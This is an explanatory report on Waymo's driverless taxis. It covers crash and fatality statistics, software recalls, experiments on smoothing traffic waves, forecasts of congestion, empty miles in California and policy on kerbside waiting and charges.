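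**Waymo's cars drive on slower roads.** Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. About 20 per cent of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so researchers can't correct for this difference directly. It probably favours Waymo most in the injury comparison, because slow crashes hurt people less. It could count against Waymo in the comparison of all crashes, because slow city streets have many junctions and parked cars. Neither benchmark adjusts for time of day, and none of these cities has much snow.

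In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo was empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. About 81 per cent of these crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of those with passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had been as likely to injure someone as those with passengers, Waymo would have had about two-fifths more injury crashes, and its reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 81 per cent to about 74. Fewer people in the cars does mean fewer injuries, but Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic from the taxis could cancel that benefit.

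**Waymo supplies most of the data.** It files the crash reports and publishes the mileage, and IIHS used both. Overstating the mileage would lower its crash rate, but Waymo would have had to triple the true figure to produce the result IIHS found. Hiding serious crashes would be difficult, since the other people involved go to the police and to their insurers. Still, Cruise, then a General Motors company, failed to fully report a 2023 crash in which one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later imposed a consent order on Cruise over this.

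Other operators don't publish their mileage, and this is the most serious gap in the evidence because a good record for Waymo is no evidence about anyone else. Cruise's driverless cars had 38 police-reportable crashes in 2023, and Waymo's had 16. Cruise would have had to drive about 22 million driverless miles that year to match Waymo's rate, but it did not release the figures needed to check whether it did.

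Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report its mileage by month and place, with separate figures for miles driven with and without a human driver. Since June 2025 the agency has required fewer reports of trivial crashes, which makes counting crashes easier. But reading every crash report by hand, as the IIHS team did, won't be practical for much larger fleets.

### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars

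At least three people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo, but the taxi's driving does not appear to have caused any of those crashes.

The first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it. By Waymo's account, a human-driven SUV then hit them from behind at high speed, and the six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the crash.

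Later in 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the motorcycle. Brad Templeton, a Forbes columnist who used to advise Waymo, wrote that the company was "apparently not at fault". The third death was in Dallas late on 7 August 2026. Police said a car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

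### What the mileage shows about deaths

A short calculation shows how far a fleet must drive before a record without deaths means much. If the true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in *N* miles is about e^(−rN). Once that chance falls below 5 per cent, the rate is too high to fit the record. Setting e^(−rN) = 0.05 gives rN = 3, or

upper limit on the rate = 3 / N

If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, that rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate above 3 deaths per 100 million miles. The American average is 1.2, so such a fleet might still be more dangerous than human drivers.

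Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this rule in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo passed 275 million miles in the second half of 2026, but it has not met RAND's test, because the test requires no deaths and there have been at least three. The test also uses a national average that includes freeways and rural roads.

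The IIHS data give a closer comparison. On non-freeway roads in the four urban areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the study's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

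Each death increases the distance a fleet must drive to rule out a rate as high as 2.2 per 100 million. The second column gives the number that replaces the 3 in the formula, and the third gives that distance.

| Fatal crashes so far | Upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show a lower rate than human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / N | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / N | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / N | 286 million |
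| 3 | 7.8 / N | 352 million |

By late October 2026 Waymo had driven about 300 million miles with three known fatal crashes. Human drivers would have been in six or seven over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about one time in ten, so the difference is not yet statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. It will be at about 350 million miles if there are no more fatal crashes, and later if there is another. This also assumes that there were no fatal crashes beyond the three known, and that the four areas are a fair guide to the cities Waymo has entered since.

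Another approach is to count only deaths that the taxi's own driving helped to cause. None of the three deaths is known to be such a case, so the same simple rule gives an upper limit of 1 per 100 million miles. The human figure would also have to leave out drivers who were merely hit, and nobody has calculated that for these cities. The limit is only a little below the national road death rate for all causes, so this doesn't show much either.

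The better evidence on deaths comes from crashes involving serious injury or death, of which Waymo has had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Most fatal crashes resemble those that cause serious injuries, so Waymo has probably reduced deaths too. This inference would fail if the software had a rare fault that caused few ordinary crashes but occasionally a terrible one. Waymo's recalls show that it has had worrying faults.

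### Recalls and open investigations

A recall of driverless software is usually an update sent to every car at once. In a recall filed in May 2026, Waymo said that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, which could lead to a loss of control (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, lists 13 Waymo taxis that reportedly drove into closed or active construction zones on freeways in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area between 11 April and 18 May. A few incidents like these hardly change a crash rate, even if one could easily have killed someone.

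The longest-running case concerns school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December, explains how its cars broke this rule. Waymo had programmed them not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes drive on because the software classified it as being in the bus's way.

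Waymo noticed the first case on 22 September, finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November, and decided in December to call the update a recall. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. By then the school district in Austin had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then went on while a student was crossing. In an email of 24 November (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), a NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

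The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin requested help from a remote assistant in Michigan near a stopped school bus. The assistant answered "No" to the car's prompt, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Six vehicles passed the bus in all, so human drivers broke the rule too. Waymo says it looked at how often people do this before deciding on the recall, but its filing gives no rate for people or for its own cars.

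On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Crash statistics don't include these incidents or cases where a taxi blocks an emergency crew, which was one of the complaints in Minneapolis.

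Another investigation concerns a Waymo that hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. NHTSA (2026) opened its investigation five days after the crash. The NTSB is conducting its own, and the cause has not yet been determined. Waymo's figures look strongest for pedestrian injuries, with 7 crashes against an expected 93, but those totals cannot show whether a careful human driver would have avoided this crash.

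## Experiments on steady driving and stop-and-go traffic

The claim that driverless cars would ease congestion rests largely on the idea that steadier driving would prevent traffic waves. On test tracks, one steadily driven car can remove most of a wave. The evidence from a real motorway is more limited, and little of it applies to the city streets where driverless taxis mostly operate.

### How a traffic wave grows

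Suppose a line of cars is moving at 30 km/h and one driver slows by 2 km/h. The driver behind reacts a moment late, after the gap has shrunk, and has to go slower than the car in front for a while to restore it. The next driver meets a slightly bigger slowdown and does the same. If each car's slowdown is 10 per cent larger than that of the car in front, it reaches about 5 km/h at the tenth car back and 13 km/h at the twentieth, and the twenty-ninth car has to stop. Engineers call a line of cars *string stable* if a slowdown shrinks as it passes back, and *string unstable* if it grows.

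The jam moves backwards because cars leave its front one at a time while others join the rear. On real motorways it travels at about 20 km/h against the traffic. If stopped cars take up 7 metres each, that speed means each driver sets off about 1.3 seconds after the one ahead.

### Jams on a ring road

Yuki Sugiyama, a physicist at Nagoya University, and colleagues showed that a stop-and-go jam can form without an accident or roadworks. The Institute of Physics' *An accident?* (2008) describes how they put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely at first. Then one driver's change of speed spread round the ring and briefly brought cars to a standstill.

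Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, moved the test indoors to find how crowded a road must be before a jam forms. Students drove between 10 and 40 identical small cars around a 314-metre ring on the floor of a baseball stadium. Traffic stayed smooth with 25 cars or fewer, jammed with 32 or 34, and could do either with 28 or 30. The threshold was 80 to 90 cars per kilometre. Japanese expressways start to jam at about 25 cars per kilometre, but cars there go three times as fast and need about three times the room.

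The students who drove on the first day were so cautious that speeds did not become more uneven as the researchers added cars, even with 40 on the ring. The researchers left most of that day's data out of their analysis, but the result suggests that stop-and-go waves can form on a crowded road, and that whether they do also depends on how people drive.

### One steady car among twenty

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, copied the Japanese ring but lengthened it to 260 metres to suit larger American cars. One of the 21 or 22 cars was an experimental self-driving vehicle from the University of Arizona. A trained person steered it throughout, and the computer controlled only its speed.

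The method was to drive one car at the average speed of the traffic. This car let a gap open when the car ahead sped away and closed it when the car ahead braked. It covered the same distance in the same time without passing the stop-and-go wave to the cars behind. In test A, the researchers gave the car's computer a target speed. In test B, a trained driver without a computer was told to hold 14 and later 16 mph. In test C, the computer calculated the average from the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap.

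The table compares the period after waves had formed with the best period under control, for all the cars on the ring.

| Test | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Flow (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: computer, speed given | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B: trained driver | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
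| C: computer alone | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The savings in fuel and braking are large and appear in all three tests. The effect on flow, which matters most for congestion, is less clear. Flow fell slightly in test C, and the highest flow in test A, 2,133 cars an hour, came after the researchers switched off the computer's control. They had told the other drivers to concentrate on catching up whenever a gap opened, so that any smoothing of the waves would come from the one car. This instruction may have made the uncontrolled traffic worse than usual.

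The target speed has to be nearly exact. In test A the best speed was 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h). At 8 metres per second, less than 2 km/h faster, the controlled car caught up with the traffic and the wave returned. On a ring an observer can measure the average speed, but on a motorway the right speed depends on traffic that the car cannot see.

### The trial on Interstate 24

A ring also has one lane and no way in or out, whereas on a motorway a long gap in front of a car encourages others to cut in. To test the idea on a motorway, the CIRCLES Consortium, a group of four universities, worked with Nissan and Tennessee's transport department. They put 100 cars, mostly Nissan Rogues, into traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. The cars had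 modified cruise control, and people steered them. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) explains how some of the control programs learned by trial and error in simulation.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) gives detailed results for one of the 100 cars, a Toyota RAV4, as it met a stop-and-go wave in the third of four lanes. On that stretch, 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle. The variance of speed, a measure of how uneven it is, was 52 per cent lower among cars up to 400 metres behind the RAV4 than among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of it. Two lanes over, where there was no controlled car, the wave continued.

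The reduction was still 52 per cent when the researchers counted cars up to 600 metres back, but it fell to 22 per cent at a kilometre and zero at 1,400 metres. If a crowded lane holds 40 cars per kilometre, 600 metres is about 24 cars, so smoothing a whole lane would take roughly one controlled car in 24, or about 4 per cent of traffic. That is close to the one in 21 used on the ring, and more than the 1 to 3 per cent that the researchers expected their cars to make up.

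A test of one car in one wave is weak evidence, because waves sometimes fade on their own. Steadier speeds also don't necessarily mean shorter trips. The RAV4 drove steadily until it caught up with the slowest part of the jam, then had to slow down like the other cars.

*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley team's work, reports that field data from the wider trial suggest energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars. The project had aimed for at least 10 per cent. The estimates rely on models that calculate energy use from how cars move, which the team checked against real cars in a laboratory. In Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), Benjamin Seibold, a Temple mathematician who worked on the trial, promised steadier rides and lower fuel costs but said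 that the cars "will not eliminate congestion".

### Why ordinary adaptive cruise control can make waves worse

Many new cars have adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down to keep a set gap from the car ahead. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), a paper from the Interstate 24 project, cites five earlier studies that found the standard version is not string stable, meaning that small changes in speed can grow as they pass back through a line of cars. The team therefore had to add estimates of the traffic further ahead.

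A computer has the same problem as a human driver if it reacts late and follows closely. In a simple model, the system aims for a speed equal to the gap divided by a set time gap *h*, and the car takes about *T* seconds to respond:

acceleration = (gap / h − speed) / T

If the speed of the car ahead rises and falls with frequency *ω*, the following car's speed does the same, multiplied by

1 / √((1 − hTω²)² + h²ω²)

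This is below 1 at every frequency only if the time gap *h* is at least twice the delay *T*. With a delay of 1 second and a gap of 1.2 seconds, a wobble that repeats every 11 seconds grows by 9 per cent with each car, and after 20 cars it is nearly six times as large. With a gap of 2.5 seconds, the same wobble shrinks by 31 per cent per car. Real systems also measure how fast the gap is closing, which helps, but a longer delay or a shorter gap still makes waves more likely.

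A driverless car would smooth traffic only if its makers gave it quick responses, a long enough gap to the car in front, or information about the road ahead.

### How the time gap sets a lane's capacity

A long gap has a cost, because it uses up road. At a steady speed, each car occupies a point on the road for the time gap plus the time its own length takes to pass:

cars per hour = 3,600 / (time gap + car length / speed)

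For cars 5 metres long, about the average in the fleet Stern and colleagues used, the formula gives these flows.

| Time gap | At 108 km/h | At 36 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 1,350 | 1,200 |
| 2 seconds | 1,662 | 1,440 |
| 1.5 seconds | 2,160 | 1,800 |
| 1 second | 3,086 | 2,400 |
| 0.5 seconds | 5,400 | 3,600 |

Suppose human drivers stay 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead. If every car were driverless and left 1 second, a fast lane would carry 43 per cent more cars. If only a quarter were driverless, it would carry 8 per cent more, because the other drivers would still leave 1.5 seconds. If all the cars left the 2 seconds that driving instructors recommend, the lane would carry 23 per cent fewer than at 1.5 seconds.

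The cautious programming that prevents crashes can therefore reduce capacity. Only a car that responds quickly can follow closely without starting waves. In the simple model, a 1-second gap prevents waves from growing only if the car's response delay is half a second or less. Cars that warn each other of braking by radio could in principle follow even more closely, but the gain would depend on how many nearby cars had the same equipment.

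### Why the result does not carry over to city streets

Traffic waves form only in long, unbroken lines of cars. In a city, traffic lights break up the line every few hundred metres, and junctions usually limit the flow. If a lane can carry 1,800 cars an hour while moving and its light is green 40 per cent of the time, at most 720 cars an hour get through. If 800 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 80 cars an hour however smoothly they approach it. Cars that set off more promptly would raise the limit somewhat, but pedestrians and cross traffic would still need time to cross.

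A vehicle that stops in a lane also blocks it, and taxis stop often. A driverless taxi that cannot find space at the kerb holds up the cars behind it just as an ordinary taxi would.

USDOT's *An Advanced Traffic Control Model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports up to 35 per cent less delay for vehicles and pedestrians at junctions when a system plans the signals and the cars' movements together. The result comes from a simulation of one representative junction and trials at a test site in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It depends on signals and cars that exchange data, not on steady driving alone.

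### The forecast for Dallas and Fort Worth

Khaled Abdelghany, an engineer at Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas, and two collaborators estimated how driverless cars would affect traffic across a whole region. They used the model that local planners use to forecast travel across 13 counties. They ran it 25 times with 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the cars driverless and compared the results with a forecast for 2045 that had none. According to SMU's *Autonomous vehicles could potentially cut DFW congestion*, traffic delay would fall by 33 per cent if all cars were driverless, and by less if only some were.

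The figure refers to delay, not total travel time. Axios' *You're not crazy; traffic in Dallas-Fort Worth is worse* (2025) estimates that the average local driver spent 69 hours in traffic in 2024, so a cut of a third would save 23 hours a year. Dallas Observer's *SMU report suggests driverless cars could cut congestion in DFW, concerns remain* quotes a lower estimate of 36 hours for Dallas, which would reduce the saving to 12 hours.

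The 33 per cent figure depends on every car being driverless, which no city is near, and on how closely the cars follow one another. Abdelghany credits "smoother and more coordinated driving", but SMU's account does not give the increase in capacity that the model assumed. The lane calculation shows that changing that assumption can turn a gain into a loss. The researchers also tested cars that communicate with traffic signals and found only a small extra benefit, which suggests that most of the improvement would be on motorways and other major roads.

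In the model, total driving time also fell by at least 19 per cent when households and jobs gradually moved from the core of the region to its edges or to other cities. This relieves the crowded centre, and commutes need not lengthen much if jobs move too, though people would drive further to work if only their homes moved. Some of the reduction may also be traffic that has left the area the model covers.

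Other Texas models, by contrast, predict more congestion. One for the Dallas–Fort Worth region by Mondal, Ruiz Juri and Bhat assumed that 40 per cent of cars were automated and that ride-hailing had 4 per cent of trips. In that model, empty trips alone added 22 million vehicle miles and significantly worsened congestion. *The Applications of GIS based Megaregion Transportation Planning Model* (2024), which covers the wider area between the state's largest cities, forecasts easier access to destinations but more congestion in urban areas.

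## Empty miles and extra travel: California's driverless taxis

Waymo's taxis in California carry a passenger for little more than half the miles they drive. One of the Texas models predicted that empty trips alone would worsen congestion, and California has records of how common such trips are. Experiments there also give some idea of how much more people would travel if they didn't have to drive.

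### What Waymo reports to the regulator

Companies that carry passengers in driverless cars in California must report their mileage to the state's Public Utilities Commission every quarter. The reports separate miles driven while waiting for a request, driving to a pick-up and carrying a passenger. Waymo keeps most other details out of the public version by claiming confidentiality.

*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) adds up Waymo's monthly totals from August 2023, when its full-time commercial service began in San Francisco, to December 2025. The cars made 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles, with a passenger aboard for 53.6 per cent of those miles.

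In the first month, the share with a passenger was only 36 per cent. It rose as the service grew, but stayed between 55 and 57 per cent from mid-2025 to the end of the year.

As the fleet grew, empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8. The share of miles driven to pick-ups fell steadily, probably because a bigger fleet has a car closer to each customer, but the share driven while waiting for a request showed no such trend. Matthew Raifman of UC Berkeley analysed the filings for January 2024 to September 2025 and found that 44 per cent of miles were empty. Cars drove two-thirds of those while waiting for a request, according to *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic*. Out of every 100 miles, cars drove roughly 56 with a passenger, 15 on the way to a pick-up and 29 while waiting.

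Uber and Lyft have much the same problem. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that their cars run empty for more than 40 per cent of their miles, and Streetsblog USA (2021) reports a range of 35 to 49 per cent across cities before the pandemic. The similarity suggests that most empty miles come from running a taxi service, because the next customer is rarely where the last one got out. In Streetsblog California's *Driverless Taxis Spend as Much Time Without Passengers as Normal Taxis* (2026), David Zipper recalls industry insiders assuring him that empty running "would fall to very low levels".

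Waymo responds that the share of empty miles depends on how densely its customers are concentrated, and it objects on the same grounds to an estimate for New York that relied on Californian figures. That is plausible, but two years of rapid growth in California did not bring the share below 43 per cent.

### How much traffic each trip creates

Dividing the miles with a passenger by their share of all miles gives the total traffic:

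miles on the road = miles with a passenger / share of miles with a passenger = 100 / 0.536 ≈ 187

The amount of extra travel depends on what the passenger would otherwise have done. The table is based on the assumptions that an Uber or Lyft runs empty for 40 per cent of its miles and that a bus would run with or without the passenger.

| Without the driverless taxi, the passenger would have | Miles on the road without it | Miles with it | Extra miles |
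|---|---|---|---|
| Taken an Uber or Lyft | 167 | 187 | 20 |
| Driven their own car | 100 | 187 | 87 |
| Taken a bus, walked or stayed at home | 0 | 187 | 187 |

Private cars also make some wasteful trips, such as a parent's drive home alone after dropping a child at school, so 87 is a little too high. Nobody has published figures on how Waymo's passengers divide among the three rows. Before the pandemic, half or fewer of Uber and Lyft's customers were switching from a car or another taxi, according to Streetsblog USA. If half of Waymo's passengers would have driven themselves and the other half would have gone without a car, every 100 miles they ride adds 137 miles of traffic.

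The taxis carried about 1.4 passengers per trip, and this barely changed over the period. Averaged over all miles, including empty ones, they carried 0.75 people each. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, give an average of 1.5 people for an American household vehicle, twice as many per mile.

Empty miles also reduce the safety gain. Waymo's injury-crash rate per mile is 82 per cent below the human benchmark, but a taxi that replaces a private car drives 187 miles for every 100 the car would have driven. The reduction per journey is therefore about 66 per cent, which is still large. If the passenger would otherwise have taken the bus, the taxi adds a small risk of a crash.

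### Four ways in which driving can grow

Waymo's filings measure only empty running, but total driving can also grow because people change how, how often and how far they travel.

- **Empty running** adds miles even if nobody travels more than before. A private driverless car could add them too, for example by driving home after dropping its owner at work to avoid paying for parking.
- **Trips taken from public transport** add a car to the road without removing a bus. If many passengers leave, the operator may also cut the service, and some of the remaining passengers will then need a car.
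- **New trips** come from people who could not or would not have driven, such as someone who is blind, or who no longer feels safe driving at night.
- **Longer trips** become attractive when travellers can spend the time working, reading or sleeping.

Economists explain the last effect by adding the cost of a traveller's time to the cost in money:

cost of a trip = money + hours × what an hour of travelling costs the traveller

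Suppose a 20-mile drive takes 40 minutes and uses $6 of fuel and wear, and the driver would pay $18 to avoid an hour at the wheel. The trip costs $18, including $12 for the driver's time. If the car drives itself and the owner can read, they might pay only $9 to avoid an hour in the car, and the same trip would cost $12. A 30-mile trip taking an hour would then cost $18, the same as the original 20-mile drive. Someone who was willing to commute 20 miles might therefore accept a house 30 miles from work.

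A taxi fare weakens this effect because it makes the trip much more expensive. The average Waymo passenger in California travelled only about 3.4 miles. If longer trips become a problem, private driverless cars or very cheap taxis are more likely to cause it.

### The chauffeur experiments

Nobody can yet buy a driverless car, so researchers at the University of California simulated one by lending people a chauffeur, who could take over the driving, collect the shopping, or take the car home without its owner.

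In the first trial, Harb, Xiao and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free driver for 60 hours in one week, and tracked their travel in that week, the week before and the week after (*Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, 2018). The total distance by car rose by 83 per cent. One retiree had warned the researchers that she would make a poor subject because she mostly made short trips around her neighbourhood, but she more than tripled her travel by car. She first put this down to novelty, but added that she had taken longer trips she had wanted to make for some time.

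Harb, Malik and colleagues repeated the test with 43 households around Sacramento between August 2019 and March 2020 (*Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, 2022). Each household had a chauffeur for 60 hours a week, for one or two weeks. The chauffeur drove the household's own car, and the household paid for fuel, tolls and parking as usual.

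Total driving rose by 60 per cent, or by 33 per cent without the miles the chauffeur drove alone, so nearly half of the increase was empty running. Most of that was the chauffeur going to pick people up or taking the car home after dropping them off. Trips by public transport fell by 71 per cent. People made only 3 or 4 per cent more trips, a change small enough to be due to chance, but their average trip was 17 per cent longer. So in Sacramento, empty running, longer trips and switching from other kinds of transport added much more driving than new trips did.

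The average hides large differences between households.

| Household | Change in miles driven | Change without the chauffeur's solo miles |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | +121% | +101% |
| Families with children | +18% | −10% |
| Drove under 127 miles a week before | +137% | +110% |
| Drove 127 to 243 miles a week before | +93% | +52% |
| Drove over 243 miles a week before | +27% | +5% |

Families with children rode fewer miles than before but added traffic because their cars also made empty trips. The people who had driven least before gained the most. One participant had a disability that prevented them from driving and had made every trip by public transport. With the chauffeur, their hour-long commute took half the time, and they travelled 156 miles for social visits in a week instead of 74. Extra driving can therefore benefit the traveller even though it adds traffic for everyone else.

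The 60 per cent figure could be too high or too low. The participants were volunteers, and two-thirds said they couldn't wait for driverless cars. Some used the week for unusual outings. The increase was 44 per cent excluding trips that started or ended outside the Sacramento region. Of the nine households that had a chauffeur for two weeks, six drove less in the second week. But 70 per cent of participants thought they would have used a real driverless car more, partly because having a stranger in the car made some of them uncomfortable. One person cancelled a late-night trip because they needed the chauffeur early the next morning.

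The experiment also could not show what happens when everyone has such a car, because forty-three households are too few to congest a region's roads. If a whole city drove 60 per cent more, traffic would slow and people would give up some of the extra trips. The figure is best read as a sign of how much people would like to travel. It is a poor guide to Waymo's current service, whose passengers pay a fare for every trip.

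### The pooled forecasts and Riggs's objection

Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, civil engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, pooled earlier studies of how driverless cars would change total driving. They found an average increase of 5.95 per cent in vehicle miles travelled, according to UT Arlington's *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (2026). The increase was about 5.3 per cent for shared cars such as taxis and 6.9 per cent for cars that aren't shared.

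Mattingly thinks even 6 per cent more traffic would be enough to jam important junctions, according to Streetsblog USA's *AVs Will Super-Charge VMT* (2026). A traffic light that lets through 720 cars an hour can handle 700. With 6 per cent more traffic, 742 cars arrive, and the queue grows by 22 cars every hour. At a junction that receives only 500 cars an hour, the same increase would hardly matter. The effect on congestion therefore depends on when and where people make the extra trips, which an average for total mileage does not show.

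William Riggs of the University of San Francisco objects that these results come from models rather than measurements. His paper *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?* (2026) found that most of the studies in the Texas analysis were simulations or used travel surveys from before ride-hailing became common. Many assume that travellers mind time in a driverless car less, which leads almost automatically to a predicted increase in driving. Few use data on actual fares, passenger numbers or how a company improves its fleet with experience.

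Streetsblog USA's opinion piece *We Must Price and Manage the Curb* (2026) wrongly described the 6 per cent as "a measured effect" and not a forecast. Pooling models can reduce the effect of one odd result, but it can't remove an assumption that most of them share. The forecasts also differ so widely that an average of 5.95 per cent looks more precise than the studies behind it. Harb, Xiao and colleagues listed predictions from 4 to 90 per cent. The highest came from a model of Lisbon in which half the travel market went to driverless taxis with one passenger each.

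Riggs's own evidence is weaker. He notes that the empty share of Waymo's miles fell from about 63 to 44 per cent after 2023, and argues that researchers should treat the cars as a system that adapts. But the fall had stopped by mid-2025. The filings also don't record whether passengers would otherwise have taken the bus or stayed at home, so they can't be used to test most of the growth in travel that the models predict. The chauffeur experiments did measure people's behaviour and found larger increases than the pooled forecast, but they involved private cars and lasted only a week or two. Riggs proposes a minimum standard for the data used in future studies, which would be most useful if it included surveys of what passengers would have done without the taxi.

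### Letting the cars wait at the kerb

Driverless taxis drive most of their empty miles while waiting for a request, so the obvious remedy is to let them park. Researchers at UC Irvine, UC Berkeley and Ajou University in South Korea simulated 1,700 driverless taxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) includes an interview with one of them, Michael Hyland. When the researchers banned the taxis from waiting at the kerb, the cars circled near places where the software predicted the next requests, and the fleet drove 564,650 kilometres a day, about 60 per cent more than when it could wait. A narrower ban, covering only residential areas and metered spaces, raised empty travel by 5.4 per cent, according to Autofleet, the company that makes the simulator.

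Waymo approached the researchers about the study and helped design the experiments. Hyland says that the researchers made the final choices and that Waymo supplied no data beyond a rough fleet size, but Autofleet says the analysis used data from Waymo. The company's involvement matters less than it might, because the direction of the result, which Hyland called "kind of obvious", was never in doubt.

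A bigger problem is that San Francisco has no such ban. Chris Kucera, a transport campaigner, points out in Streetsblog SF's *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026) that the taxis may already use any free space if they follow the parking rules. The 60 per cent is therefore the effect of a ban the city doesn't have, so the city couldn't make that saving. The real fleet can already park, yet it still drives about 29 of every 100 miles while waiting.

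Those 29 miles are the most that more parking could save. If every taxi stopped as soon as it dropped someone off and stayed there until the next request, taxis would drive about 126 miles for every 100 with a passenger, instead of 179 at Raifman's 44 per cent. The real saving would be smaller, because some of the driving between requests moves cars closer to their next customers.

Parked taxis also take up space that a city might want for deliveries, bus lanes or cycle lanes. In Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), Arielle Fleisher, a policy manager at Waymo, argues that taxis use the kerb well because they come and go. She says a space used by taxis could bring local shops eight to ten times as many potential customer visits as one that only stores private cars. Kucera replies that an empty taxi outside a shop may have nothing to do with its customers, whereas the owner of a parked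 car might go in. Fleisher's figure counts possible trips nearby, so it doesn't show how many people would visit the shops.

### Charges and shared rides

Kucera would let the taxis wait for a fee, and thinks a modest one would still cost the company less than driving around empty, but this depends on the price. In Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, Abdelhalim estimates that Waymo's California cars spent 3.5 million hours between passengers in 2025. At downtown rates, parking for that long would have cost $17 million to $27 million, or roughly $5 to $8 an hour. If an empty mile costs the company 40 cents and a waiting car averages 10 mph, circling costs only $4 an hour, so the company would save money by keeping the car in traffic. A charge of 50 cents on each empty mile would raise the cost of circling to $9 an hour and make parking cheaper.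 Charging for parking but not for empty miles could therefore make traffic worse.

Abdelhalim also wants driverless fleets to pay by the mile, because electric taxis pay no fuel tax. He estimates that petrol SUVs driving as far as Waymo's California fleet did in 2025 would have paid more than $2.7 million in fuel tax, which is about 4 cents a mile. A charge at that rate would help pay for roads, but it would add only about 11 cents for the 2.8 empty miles driven for an average trip. A charge of 50 cents a mile would add $1.40, enough to give the company a reason to reduce empty miles.

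A charge on empty miles would not address passengers who switch from the bus or travel further. Charging for all driving on crowded roads would cover those trips too, but most American households own a car and would resist it. Walker Smith and Wansley argue that a few taxi companies are easier to charge than millions of drivers, and that charging the companies will get harder as their taxis become popular. Harb, Malik and colleagues recommend strict limits or charges on empty trips in congested places, with easier terms for people who have trouble getting around.

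In California, state agencies control the size of driverless taxi fleets, their hours and where they may drive, so San Francisco can't cap the number of taxis, the remedy Kucera sees as most direct.

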